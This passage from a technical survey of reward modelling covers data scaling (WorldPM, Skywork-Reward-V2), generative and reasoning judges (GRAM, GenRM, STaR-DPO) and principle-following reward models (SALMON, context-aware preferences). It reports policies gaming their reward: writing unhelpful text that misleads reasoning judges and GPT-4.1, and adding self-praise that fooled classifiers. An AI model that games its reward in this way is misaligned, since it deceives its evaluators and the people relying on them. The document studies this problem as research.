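Most of the classifiers described so far learned from fairly small or narrow datasets. Anthropic's early chatbot project, for example, had about 160,000 comparisons. If longer answers usually win in such data, a classifier has few examples from which to learn when a shorter one is better. Poor generalisation may therefore be caused by the data rather than the classifier. With enough varied comparisons, few preferences would be new to the model, and shortcuts such as length would predict the labels too poorly for the model to rely on them. Two projects from 2025 tested this idea on a large scale, both using ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

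### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used preference data from public forums, where readers vote answers up or down. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Data from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, gave better results than Reddit or Quora data on all five benchmarks. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone worked almost as well, even for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer (62.9% against 62.8%). Some of what people value in an answer evidently carries over from one subject to another.

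The researchers then built about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the winner. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once, and tracked the log loss on other people's test sets as the training data grew. The results depended on the kind of test:

- Adversarial tests pair a sound answer with an attractive but flawed one, such as an answer with an inserted factual error. Models of every size kept improving with more data.
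- Objective tests have answers that someone can check, as in coding and mathematics. The 72-billion model improved on all six. The 7-billion model improved weakly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest model improved on none.
- Subjective tests record which answer a judge liked better. The judges were visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website for comparing chatbots), the trained annotators of a dataset called HelpSteer2, and GPT-4. No model improved with more data, and in some cases the loss rose.

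Length explains part of this difference. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out StackExchange pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter answer had won. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data. This is good evidence that more data weakens the shortcut of preferring longer answers. Because the pairs were held out, the model must have learned something general about when short answers are better.

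But some judges like long answers, and a model that stops favouring length will agree with them less often. When the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-labelled tests, though more data still did not help. The researchers suspect that StackExchange voters and the judges disagree about other things too.

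An experiment with two automated judges supports the same conclusion. The researchers used their models to pick the best of 256 chatbot answers to each prompt. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, the picks kept improving up to 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instructions and tends to favour length, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 600,000. Training on more votes made the model better at predicting StackExchange's voters but, past some point, worse at predicting AlpacaEval's judge. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that better annotation and better ways of modelling preferences matter more for progress on subjective preferences than more pre-training data does.

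### Forty million pairs and a great deal of cleaning

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after cleaning. They used these to train classifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models.

In the first stage of cleaning, language models wrote a guideline for judging each pair and estimated how objective and how controversial the pair was. Human annotators checked a small set of pairs using the guidelines, search engines and other tools. The researchers then trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs that it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data. Language models labelled those, using human-checked pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. To filter the remaining millions, the researchers trained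 a second reward model on human-checked labels only. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the first reward model or the language models.

Cleaning the data mattered more than adding more of it. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve the starting model, but about 290,000 cleaned pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter classifier to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Human annotation also helped more when annotators had guidelines and tools. It then raised the average benchmark score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers.

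The next table compares the new 8-billion-parameter Llama classifier with its predecessor, which has the same base model but was trained on only about 80,000 preference pairs. The last row shows results on RMGAP, the benchmark in which the prompt determines which of several answers is suitable.

| Benchmark | What makes an answer right | 80,000 pairs | 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mixed criteria, one fixed label per pair | 92.5 | 96.4 |
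| RewardBench 2 | Mixed criteria, harder examples | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | The choice of a Chatbot Arena visitor | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | A checkable solution | 60.3 | 83.4 |
| RMB | GPT-4's ratings | 69.2 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | Sound content, whatever the style | 71.8 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness on difficult tasks | 62.0 | 80.0 |
| RMGAP, pairs | The style that the prompt calls for | 64.7 | 68.0 |

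The new classifier also relies much less on style. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for an updated version of the old classifier and 54.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The 15-point gain on PPE Preference suggests that careful labels can improve predictions of people's choices, even though forum votes did not.

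These scores may overstate how well the Llama classifier judges unfamiliar pairs. The Llama and Qwen classifiers were about equally good at 3 to 4 billion parameters, averaging 77.1 and 77.8 on the first seven benchmarks. At 8 billion, the Llama classifier averaged 85.8 and the Qwen one 79.3, although both had trained on the same pairs. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter check later found no leaks. But the same Llama classifier came last in the competition by Luo and colleagues, which used pairs on which reward models disagree, though that competition had its own problems.

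### New prompts or new criteria

The first seven benchmarks mostly test reward models on new prompts. They test for correct, safe or generally preferred answers, and the training data has many examples of each. Information-seeking and coding requests make up more than 70% of the training data. The criterion may vary between prompts, but each pair has a single right answer, whoever is asking.

RMGAP comes closer to testing new criteria, because the same answer can be right for one prompt and wrong for another. Its answers differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For example, a precise legal definition of armed robbery should be terse and formal, while an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop should be casual and longer. With more than 300 times as much data, the Llama classifier gained 3.3 points on RMGAP's pairs, compared with an average of 15.7 on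 the other seven benchmarks. Its accuracy at picking the best of four answers rose from 42.1% to 46.6%.

Zhou and Li had language models write both the prompts and the answers, so some labels may be debatable and a perfect score may be out of reach. Public datasets also rarely include examples where the same answer wins under one prompt and loses under another. Adding such examples might well help, since the prompt contains the information the classifier needs. Other approaches have not clearly done better on this test. A general language model with 235 billion parameters ranked the four answers about as well as the best Skywork classifier. However, it gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the classifier.

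*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests taste in creative writing, using 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese. Its developers first screened out answers with objective faults. Zhou and Li point out that it still applies a fixed criterion, so a high score would show that a classifier had learned one kind of taste.

EvalueSteer is a clearer test of new criteria, because the right answer can change when only the user changes. Skywork-Qwen-3-8B, which belongs to the new series, was one of the classifiers that made little use of the users' values in that test, so even training on 26 million pairs had not solved the problem.

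### Deciding which preferences are noise

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* trained classifiers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found a formula that closely fits how they improve with more data, but a single reward model supplied every label. More labels would not raise accuracy above the 50% limit on pairs that two groups rank in opposite ways.

This limit may hardly affect a benchmark average. Language models estimated that 6.2% of the pairs in the Skywork data are highly controversial and another 20% are moderately so. Suppose two equally large groups disagreed on every highly controversial pair and agreed on all the others. A single ranking could still be right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two groups. If they also disagreed on every moderately controversial pair, it could be right 86.9% of the time. Better data could therefore improve an ordinary classifier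 a great deal on most requests. But it would still be wrong for one of the groups on every pair where they disagree, and the average would not show which pairs those are.

Cleaning can also remove the evidence that people disagree. Liu and colleagues took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, swapped the winner and loser, and trained on them as well, which raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Swapping corrects the label if a program with a bug was wrongly marked as the winner, but it turns a record of a minority's taste into another example of the majority's. They list conflicts between groups of annotators among the inconsistencies that their procedure deals with, but acknowledge that their guidelines may not capture minority preferences and that one reward model may not be able to represent conflicting ones.

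*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled preferences can't distinguish full agreement from an even split. That claim is too strong for a model trained on individual choices, because agreement produces a large gap between two scores and an even split produces none. But such a model can't distinguish an even split among people with strong opinions from indifference, since both produce a gap of zero. The criticism applies better to forum data, because a label based on net votes doesn't show how many voters disagreed.

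*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on 186,000 chatbot answers, using a language model to infer from each conversation how satisfied the user was. The reward model estimates the chances that satisfaction exceeds the first, second and third of four levels, then adds them to 1, so chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, beating much larger classifiers. It scored 62.5% at predicting Chatbot Arena visitors' choices, slightly below the 64.2% of two 70-billion-parameter classifiers.

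Users often complained when the chatbot refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues judged 572 of these complaints unjustified and corrected the labels, which changed about 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where refusing was right, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests, where answering was right. For these complaints, the researchers replaced the users' preferences with their own when they prepared the data.

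The same study found that, for a given number of examples, data from ten times as many users produced a more accurate reward model. Accuracy was measured on a part of RM-Bench that tests skills such as mathematics, coding and safety, so the result suggests that a wider range of users provides a more reliable signal about general quality. It does not suggest that the model suits each user's tastes better.

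### Making a new preference cheap to learn

Large-scale training can also help a reward model learn a new preference later. Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, with and without prior training on forum votes. The prior training raised accuracy on mathematics from 69.9% to 77.2%, and on Chatbot Arena visitors' choices from 64.8% to 66.7%. When they fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons instead, the gains shrank to 3.7 and 0.8 points.

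GRAM starts with answers that nobody has labelled. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, kept the language model's usual output layer, so the model reads a prompt with two answers and predicts the letter of the better one. This makes it a generative reward model, although it gives no reasons. Its training has two stages:

1. The model learns to write two different answers to a prompt. This requires pairs of answers but no preferences. The researchers used 400,000 pairs from a public collection and ignored the labels.
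2. The model learns from general preference data to predict which answer people preferred.

A developer can then fine-tune the model with a small number of labels for a new task.

In the second stage, the researchers used label smoothing, which means training the model to give the preferred answer a probability of 90% instead of 100%. If $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's lead, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) + 0.1\,\Delta$$

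This loss is smallest when $\Delta = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, and a wider lead increases it. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the lead widens.

The researchers compared three reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the same preference data. They used three test sets, only the first of which comes from the same source as the training data.

| Reward model | Same source | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
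|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Letter prediction, second stage only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

On RewardBench, GRAM beats the classifier by 11 points. Slightly more than half of that lead comes from replacing the score with a letter, and the rest comes from the unlabelled answers and label smoothing.

To test how well GRAM adapts, Wang, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons of summaries or of harmlessness. With 3,000 summary comparisons, it reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on all 92,000. But the public collection already included summarisation data, so summarisation was probably not entirely new to GRAM.

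In a separate, cleaner test, the researchers removed the summarisation data from the unlabelled pairs, then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 summary comparisons. Accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 56.5% without the first stage and 74.7% when the first stage used only summaries. Unlabelled answers therefore help with an unfamiliar task, but they help more if they resemble the answers the model will judge.

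*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses a different first stage, in which the reward model learns to tell the outputs of different policies apart. It reports that performance improves predictably with scale. *GRAM-R²* (2025) extends GRAM by using unlabelled data to train the model to reason before it judges.

A company with a new task can afford to collect a few thousand labels, but a single user is unlikely to provide anywhere near that many. A developer with two groups of users whose preferences are opposed would also need to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each group.

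## Replacing the score with a written verdict: GenRM

More than half of GRAM's lead over a classifier on RewardBench came from predicting the letter of the better answer instead of scoring each answer. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had already made this change in *Generative Reward Models*, and also had the model write out its reasons before the verdict. They called the approach GenRM. Its scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the best Skywork classifier of the same size does about 14 points better on RewardBench. But Mahan and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model on the same comparisons, so their experiments help to separate the effect of a written verdict from that of better data.

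### From a score to a verdict

A classifier reads one answer at a time, and the preference comes from subtracting one score from the other. Like GRAM, GenRM instead reads both answers together and predicts the letter of the better one. Training raises the probability of the correct letter $I$ by minimising

$$-\log \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all answers can be ranked in one order, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. GenRM drops this assumption by judging each pair separately, so it can represent circular preferences, in which C beats A. But its verdicts can also be inconsistent. For example, swapping the order of the two answers can change the winner.

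Many reinforcement-learning algorithms need a number for each answer. Mahan and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with a reference answer and converting $p$, the probability of beating it, into a lead in score:

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An answer with a 75% chance of winning would therefore score 1.10 higher than the other answer. No policy was trained this way, so all the results are about ranking fixed pairs of answers.

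### Learning to reason from right and wrong verdicts

Preference datasets rarely record why one answer won. To teach a model to reason without such records, Mahan and colleagues adapted STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning:

1. The model reads a comparison and writes its reasons, followed by a verdict.
2. The researchers check the verdict against the label in the dataset.
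3. In STaR-SFT (supervised fine-tuning), the model learns to reproduce the judgments that reached the right verdict. In STaR-DPO, it learns to make those judgments more probable relative to judgments that reached the wrong one.
4. The updated model repeats the process on new comparisons.

There were three rounds, each using a different third of the dataset.

DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. If $j_w$ is a judgment with the right verdict, $j_l$ is one with the wrong verdict and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, the loss is

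$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(j_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(j_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j_l)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a log ratio in place of each score. With $\beta = 1$, the value Mahan and colleagues used, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right judgment and halves that of the wrong one, the loss falls to 0.22.

The wrong judgments mattered. On UltraFeedback, the dataset with labels from GPT-4, STaR-SFT scored 67.4%, about the same as the untrained model's 67.8%, probably because the model could already write judgments like the ones it was copying. Checking the verdict also lets through a lot of poor reasoning, since a guess between two verdicts is right half the time. Raychev and colleagues got a similar result two years later with a judge of short stories. STaR raised its accuracy only from 60.0% to 60.7%,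 while GRPO raised it to 83.2%. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### The same training data, tested on new tasks

In the first experiment, all the trained models started from Llama 3.1 8B and used UltraFeedback as training data. The Bradley-Terry classifier, a pairwise reward model called PairRM, GenRM without reasoning, and STaR-DPO all scored about 73% to 74% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. They differed more on RewardBench, where STaR-DPO scored 81.9% and GenRM without reasoning 78.9%. The classifier and PairRM both scored lower than GenRM. The untrained model scored 77.8% when it reasoned before its verdict.

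Much of STaR-DPO's lead over GenRM came from safety, one of RewardBench's four categories, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%. If the categories count equally, this difference accounts for at least 2.3 points of the 3-point lead. The two scored about the same on the other three categories.

One example shows how reasoning can help. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", and answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chose B for its extra detail. The STaR-DPO model's reasoning also mentioned A's lack of detail, but the model chose A because the user had asked for two species and B named three.

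The second experiment used UltraInteract, a dataset about mathematics, coding and logic. The classifiers reached about 94% on held-out pairs, ahead of STaR-DPO's 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning category, STaR-DPO scored 87.2%, the untrained judge 76.6%, GenRM without reasoning 70.8% and the Bradley-Terry classifier below 50%. Mahan and colleagues did not investigate why. A result below chance suggests the classifier had learned a cue that predicted the better answer in UltraInteract but the worse one in RewardBench.

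In these experiments, written reasoning worked better than a bare verdict, and a bare verdict worked better than a score. *Think Twice* (2025) compared published reward models more broadly, on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, and found that generative models did not consistently beat classifiers. Models trained to reason beat both groups if they had more than 14 billion parameters, but some small ones did worse than even the weaker classifiers. One with 7 billion parameters averaged 64.3%, compared with 78.8% for a leading 70-billion-parameter classifier. That classifier scored only about 70% on RM-Bench and RMB, far below the smaller Skywork classifier trained on 26 million pairs, so its low scores there may be largely due to its training data.

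### Reasons written after the verdict

Mahan and colleagues also tried a simpler way to obtain reasons. They told a model which answer had won and asked it to explain why, then trained the reward model on the explanation and the verdict. The table shows RewardBench scores, averaged over all categories, across three rounds of training on UltraInteract.

| Round | STaR-DPO, UltraInteract | STaR-DPO, RewardBench | Explanations after the fact, UltraInteract | Explanations after the fact, RewardBench |
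|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 79.9 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| 3 | 90.2 | 79.2 | 90.8 | 58.2 |

A developer who tested only on UltraInteract would have picked the model trained on after-the-fact explanations, although it scored 21 points lower on RewardBench and its score there fell with each round. The same happened on a smaller scale with UltraFeedback, where the RewardBench score fell from 75.8% to 69.5%.

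The researchers suggest that these explanations were unlike anything the model would have written itself, so it learned to imitate them on familiar comparisons but wrote different reasons on new tasks, which training had not improved. This is uncertain, partly because the learning rate was 20 times higher than for STaR-DPO, so the model may simply have lost more of its original abilities. In another test, the first round used reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and later rounds used the reward model's own. The later rounds should have helped if using another model's reasoning were the whole problem, but the RewardBench score fell from 77.1% to 63.4%. When GPT-4 supplied the first round instead, the score rose from 69.6% to 78.3%.

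A generative reward model can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared critiques written by several of these models with human critiques of the same answers. For most of the models, 20% to 30% of the correct verdicts came with a critique that was wrong or dwelt on minor points. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 44%. These figures may be somewhat high, because a critique can be sound without matching the human one. Still, rewarding a model for matching the main points of the human critique as well as for reaching the right verdict made its verdicts more accurate than rewarding it for the verdict alone.

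### The cost of 32 votes

The GenRM scores above use the majority verdict from 32 judgments of each pair. The STaR-DPO model that scored 81.9% on RewardBench this way scored 78.5% with a single judgment, slightly below GenRM without reasoning. So after training on UltraFeedback, reasoning improved on a verdict without reasoning only when the researchers also took a majority vote over many judgments.

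Generating many judgments for each comparison takes a lot of computation. The judgment about ocean animals is about 130 words long, so 32 of them would take more than 4,000 words to compare answers of three and eight words. This may be acceptable for labelling a dataset once, but during reinforcement learning the reward model has to keep judging new answers. Raychev and colleagues found that extra votes improved accuracy only modestly, so they used one judgment for each order of the two answers when they trained policies.

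### How a small change in the reward affects generalisation

The log ratio in the DPO loss, which is the difference between two logarithms, can also serve directly as the reward for an answer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is an implicit reward model. It differs from a classifier, or explicit reward model, only in how it calculates the reward, so Razin et al. could train both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss. In one test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and training favoured four replies that agreed over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model learned this perfectly. On paraphrases of these replies, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

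The explanation lies in what one training step does to an answer outside the training data. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states of the winner and loser, and the hidden states themselves stay fixed, the step changes an explicit model's score for a new answer in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\, h_w - h_l \rangle$$

This inner product is large when the new answer's hidden state resembles the winner's more than the loser's. Hidden states reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the winner also gets a higher reward. An implicit model instead raises the probability of the winner's exact words. Because the probabilities of all next words add up to 1, this can take probability away from a synonym that would fit in the same place, lowering the reward of a paraphrase that uses it.

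Razin et al. also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. The implicit model recognised the correct cycle in 99.3% of test pairs but could not write any, so learning to recognise good answers does not require learning to write them.

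However, implicit models are not worse at everything. The next table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. "New wording" includes paraphrases and translations for the models trained on UltraFeedback, and a different set of mathematics answers for those trained on RewardMATH.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
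| | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Whether an explicit or implicit reward model generalises better depends on what changes. An explicit model generalises better to new wording, but an implicit model trained on general chat scored 10 points higher on mathematics and code. Razin et al. also tested a generative reward model that answers yes or no to whether an answer is good, which behaved much like the explicit models. The written verdict therefore does not by itself explain why GenRM did better than a classifier in Mahan and colleagues' experiments. GenRM also compares the two answers side by side, which the yes-or-no model does not.

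### Why a more accurate judge can be a worse teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training a policy also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers its policy is likely to write. If $V$ is the average variance of those scores, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores are further apart. The same reward model can give widely spaced scores to one policy's answers and similar scores to another's, so a benchmark that ignores the policy cannot determine which reward model is best. Some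 of the proofs assume a highly simplified policy, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters gave consistent results.

Once a model has written in its reasoning that A is better, it gives the letter A a probability close to 1. If several answers all beat the reference answer, they get nearly the same reward, and the policy learns little about which is best.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, propose basing rewards only on how the answers rank. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, the generative reward model compares them, and each answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins. The researchers trained generative models and classifiers on HelpSteer3, then used them to train a Llama 3.1 8B policy. The table gives the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 27.4% before this training. In these runs, the policy reasoned before it answered.

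| Source of the reward | 3-billion-parameter reward model | 8-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Probability of the verdict, after reasoning | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Probability of the verdict, without reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Number of wins | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Number of wins, eight votes per comparison | 37.8 | 40.0 |

The generative models ranked answers on fixed benchmarks much better than the classifiers did, but with the usual probability-based reward they trained only slightly better policies. Counting each answer's wins instead helped more than switching from a classifier to a generative model. Wang and colleagues did not try this with the classifiers, but classifier scores also rank the answers, so part of the gain may be available without a generative model. The comparison also favours the generative models because only they were trained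 on human-written explanations.

### Reasoning judges against answer-only judges

Raychev and colleagues found a similar gap in October 2026, when their reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on fixed pairs but usually trained worse policies. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger model stood in for human readers. The experiment had four stages:

1. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the winner. This "Gold" model gives only a verdict.
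2. Gold relabelled about 21,800 other pairs, and smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from its labels. Answer-only judges used supervised fine-tuning, and reasoning judges used GRPO.
3. Each judge then trained a policy through online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and the policy learned to make stories like the winner more probable.
4. Gold compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings.

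Policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating than those trained with reasoning judges in seven of eight matched settings. The exception was the smallest policy, for which the reasoning judge led by 35 points. Across all eight settings, the answer-only judges led by an average of 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five settings, their lead was larger than chance variation in Gold's comparisons would explain. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges.

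Even within one kind of judge, higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy. The researchers saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. A version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

Reasoning may not have caused the weaker policies, partly because the judges were also trained differently. Gold may also have favoured the answer-only judges, because it is an answer-only model from the same family. As a check, a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared the policies' best stories in two of the settings. It chose the story from the answer-only policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to support either side. Repetitive writing could also get high ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak had the same opening line,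 which a person reading several of them would probably dislike.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and got the opposite ranking. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It gave low ratings to policies trained with answer-only judges of any size, while policies trained with reasoning judges got very high ratings. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the successful policy was writing unhelpful text that misled the reference judge. This text also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on a public creative-writing benchmark, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

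The reasoning judges had this effect only if they had first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained only by reinforcement learning scored 85.1 for agreement with the reference judge, where 100 is perfect, and one that had also imitated its reasoning scored 85.9. The reference judge gave low ratings to policies trained with the first judge and high ratings to those trained with the second. An answer-only judge given a list of criteria for each prompt scored 89.7, higher than either, but its policies still received low ratings.

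In both studies, the judges that worked most like the reference judge did best. These were answer-only judges in the study by Raychev and colleagues, and reasoning judges in the study by Liu and colleagues. The ratings may therefore partly measure this similarity instead of the quality of the writing, and only human readers could settle which judges train better policies. Neither study included classifiers with a scoring layer, so neither shows whether a written verdict is a better training signal than a score.

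### New tasks, but few new preferences

Nearly all of this evidence concerns new tasks or new wording rather than new preferences. A correct proof is better than a flawed one in both UltraInteract and RewardBench, and a paraphrased expression of agreement keeps its meaning. The policies in Raychev and colleagues' study wrote new stories, but Gold applied the same preferences throughout.

Mahan and colleagues came closest to testing a new preference when they trained models on UltraInteract and tested them on RewardBench's chat and safety categories. UltraInteract's comparisons of mathematics and code give little information about the qualities those categories depend on, such as helpfulness and caution. STaR-DPO scored 75.0% and the untrained judge scored 78.0%, so the model's ability to judge these qualities must have come from its earlier training as a general chatbot. STaR-DPO preserved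 most of that ability, while the classifiers lost much more of it. This is an advantage when the new criterion is one that general language models can already judge, but it would not help with an unusual or personal preference.

Mahan and colleagues hope that generative reward models can serve people with conflicting views, because such models can represent the reasons behind a preference. They did not test this, and written reasons do not remove the 50% limit. GenRM can argue well for either of two opposed preferences, but its input does not show which argument applies. A 20 to 12 split among its 32 votes could reflect a real division among users, but taking the majority verdict discards that information.

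A developer could supply the missing criterion in GenRM's instructions. These define the better answer by its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and exclude length as a factor. A developer could rewrite them for a user who values brevity above depth. Mahan and colleagues used the same list of qualities in training and testing, so their results do not show whether GenRM would follow a different one.

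## Stating the criterion in words: RewardAnything

A developer who wants shorter answers can write a principle such as "prefer the more concise answer". If the reward model takes that principle as input and follows it, the 50% limit no longer applies, because the input specifies which preference to use. Such a principle also requires much less inference than the profiles in EvalueSteer did.

RewardAnything, released in 2025, is a generative reward model trained to follow principles stated in words. Two earlier projects trained classifiers to do the same, which shows that a reward model can follow a stated criterion and still output a single number.

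### A classifier that reads principles

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) kept the usual scoring layer but added a few principles to the model's input, after the prompt and the answer. For the training data, a language model compared pairs of answers under one principle at a time, producing a score for how strongly it favoured one answer. Each training example combined several principles, some of them reversed, and took its label from the principle under which the model's preference was strongest.

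Suppose conciseness favours answer A by 2.0 and honesty favours answer B by 0.5, so the label is A. Reversing the conciseness principle, so that it favours answers that avoid the point, changes the label to B. The reward model therefore has to use the principles to predict the label.

The next table shows the model's accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons with different principles in the input. For the last column, the researchers added a few sentences of self-praise to the answers to imitate a trick their policies had learned during reinforcement learning.

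| Principles in the input | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Harmlessness | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| No comments on one's own answer | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| None (ordinary classifier) | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |

Changing the principles moved accuracy in the expected direction, with no change to the weights. A new principle also stopped the self-praise from working, whereas Anthropic would have collected new comparisons to fix this. The 89.8% accuracy overstates how well the model judged helpfulness, though. It is far above the model's accuracy on the unaltered pairs, so the self-praise must have marked the worse answer, and a model could score well just by spotting it. With the principles about helpfulness and harmlessness, the model was also much easier to fool than the ordinary classifier.

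### Training on preferences that reverse

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset in which every prompt has two good answers and two reasonable criteria, each favouring a different answer, so the criterion alone decides the winner. In one example, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer wins if the criterion is verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other wins if the criterion is the effect on the food industry. A second version of the dataset replaces each criterion with a scenario that implies it, such as a student writing for a nutrition class.

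The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter classifier on about 20,000 of these examples and 13,000 ordinary comparisons. It still scored each answer separately with a single number. Multifaceted Bench, in the last row, comes from another research group and uses system prompts as criteria.

| Test | Classifier, no criterion | Classifier, with criterion | Fine-tuned classifier, with criterion | GPT-4 Turbo, with criterion |
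|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals, stated criterion | 51.0 | 86.7 | 98.5 | 90.1 |
| Reversals, scenario | 51.0 | 74.9 | 96.2 | 74.8 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6 | 67.9 | 78.7 | 64.0 |

Without the criterion, the classifier's accuracy was necessarily at the 50% limit. Given the criterion, it judged most pairs correctly even before fine-tuning. The 98.5% comes from test pairs that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the same way as the training pairs, and the researchers designed them to be easy to judge once the criterion is known. Multifaceted Bench is a better test of generalisation, and the gain there was 11 points.

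Training on criteria that reverse the preference seems to matter more than just including a criterion, because a model can learn to ignore a criterion if the same answer is preferred without it. When Pitis and colleagues trained the same classifier on 40,000 pairs from a dataset whose criteria seldom change the preferred answer, its accuracy on Multifaceted Bench fell to 64.1%.

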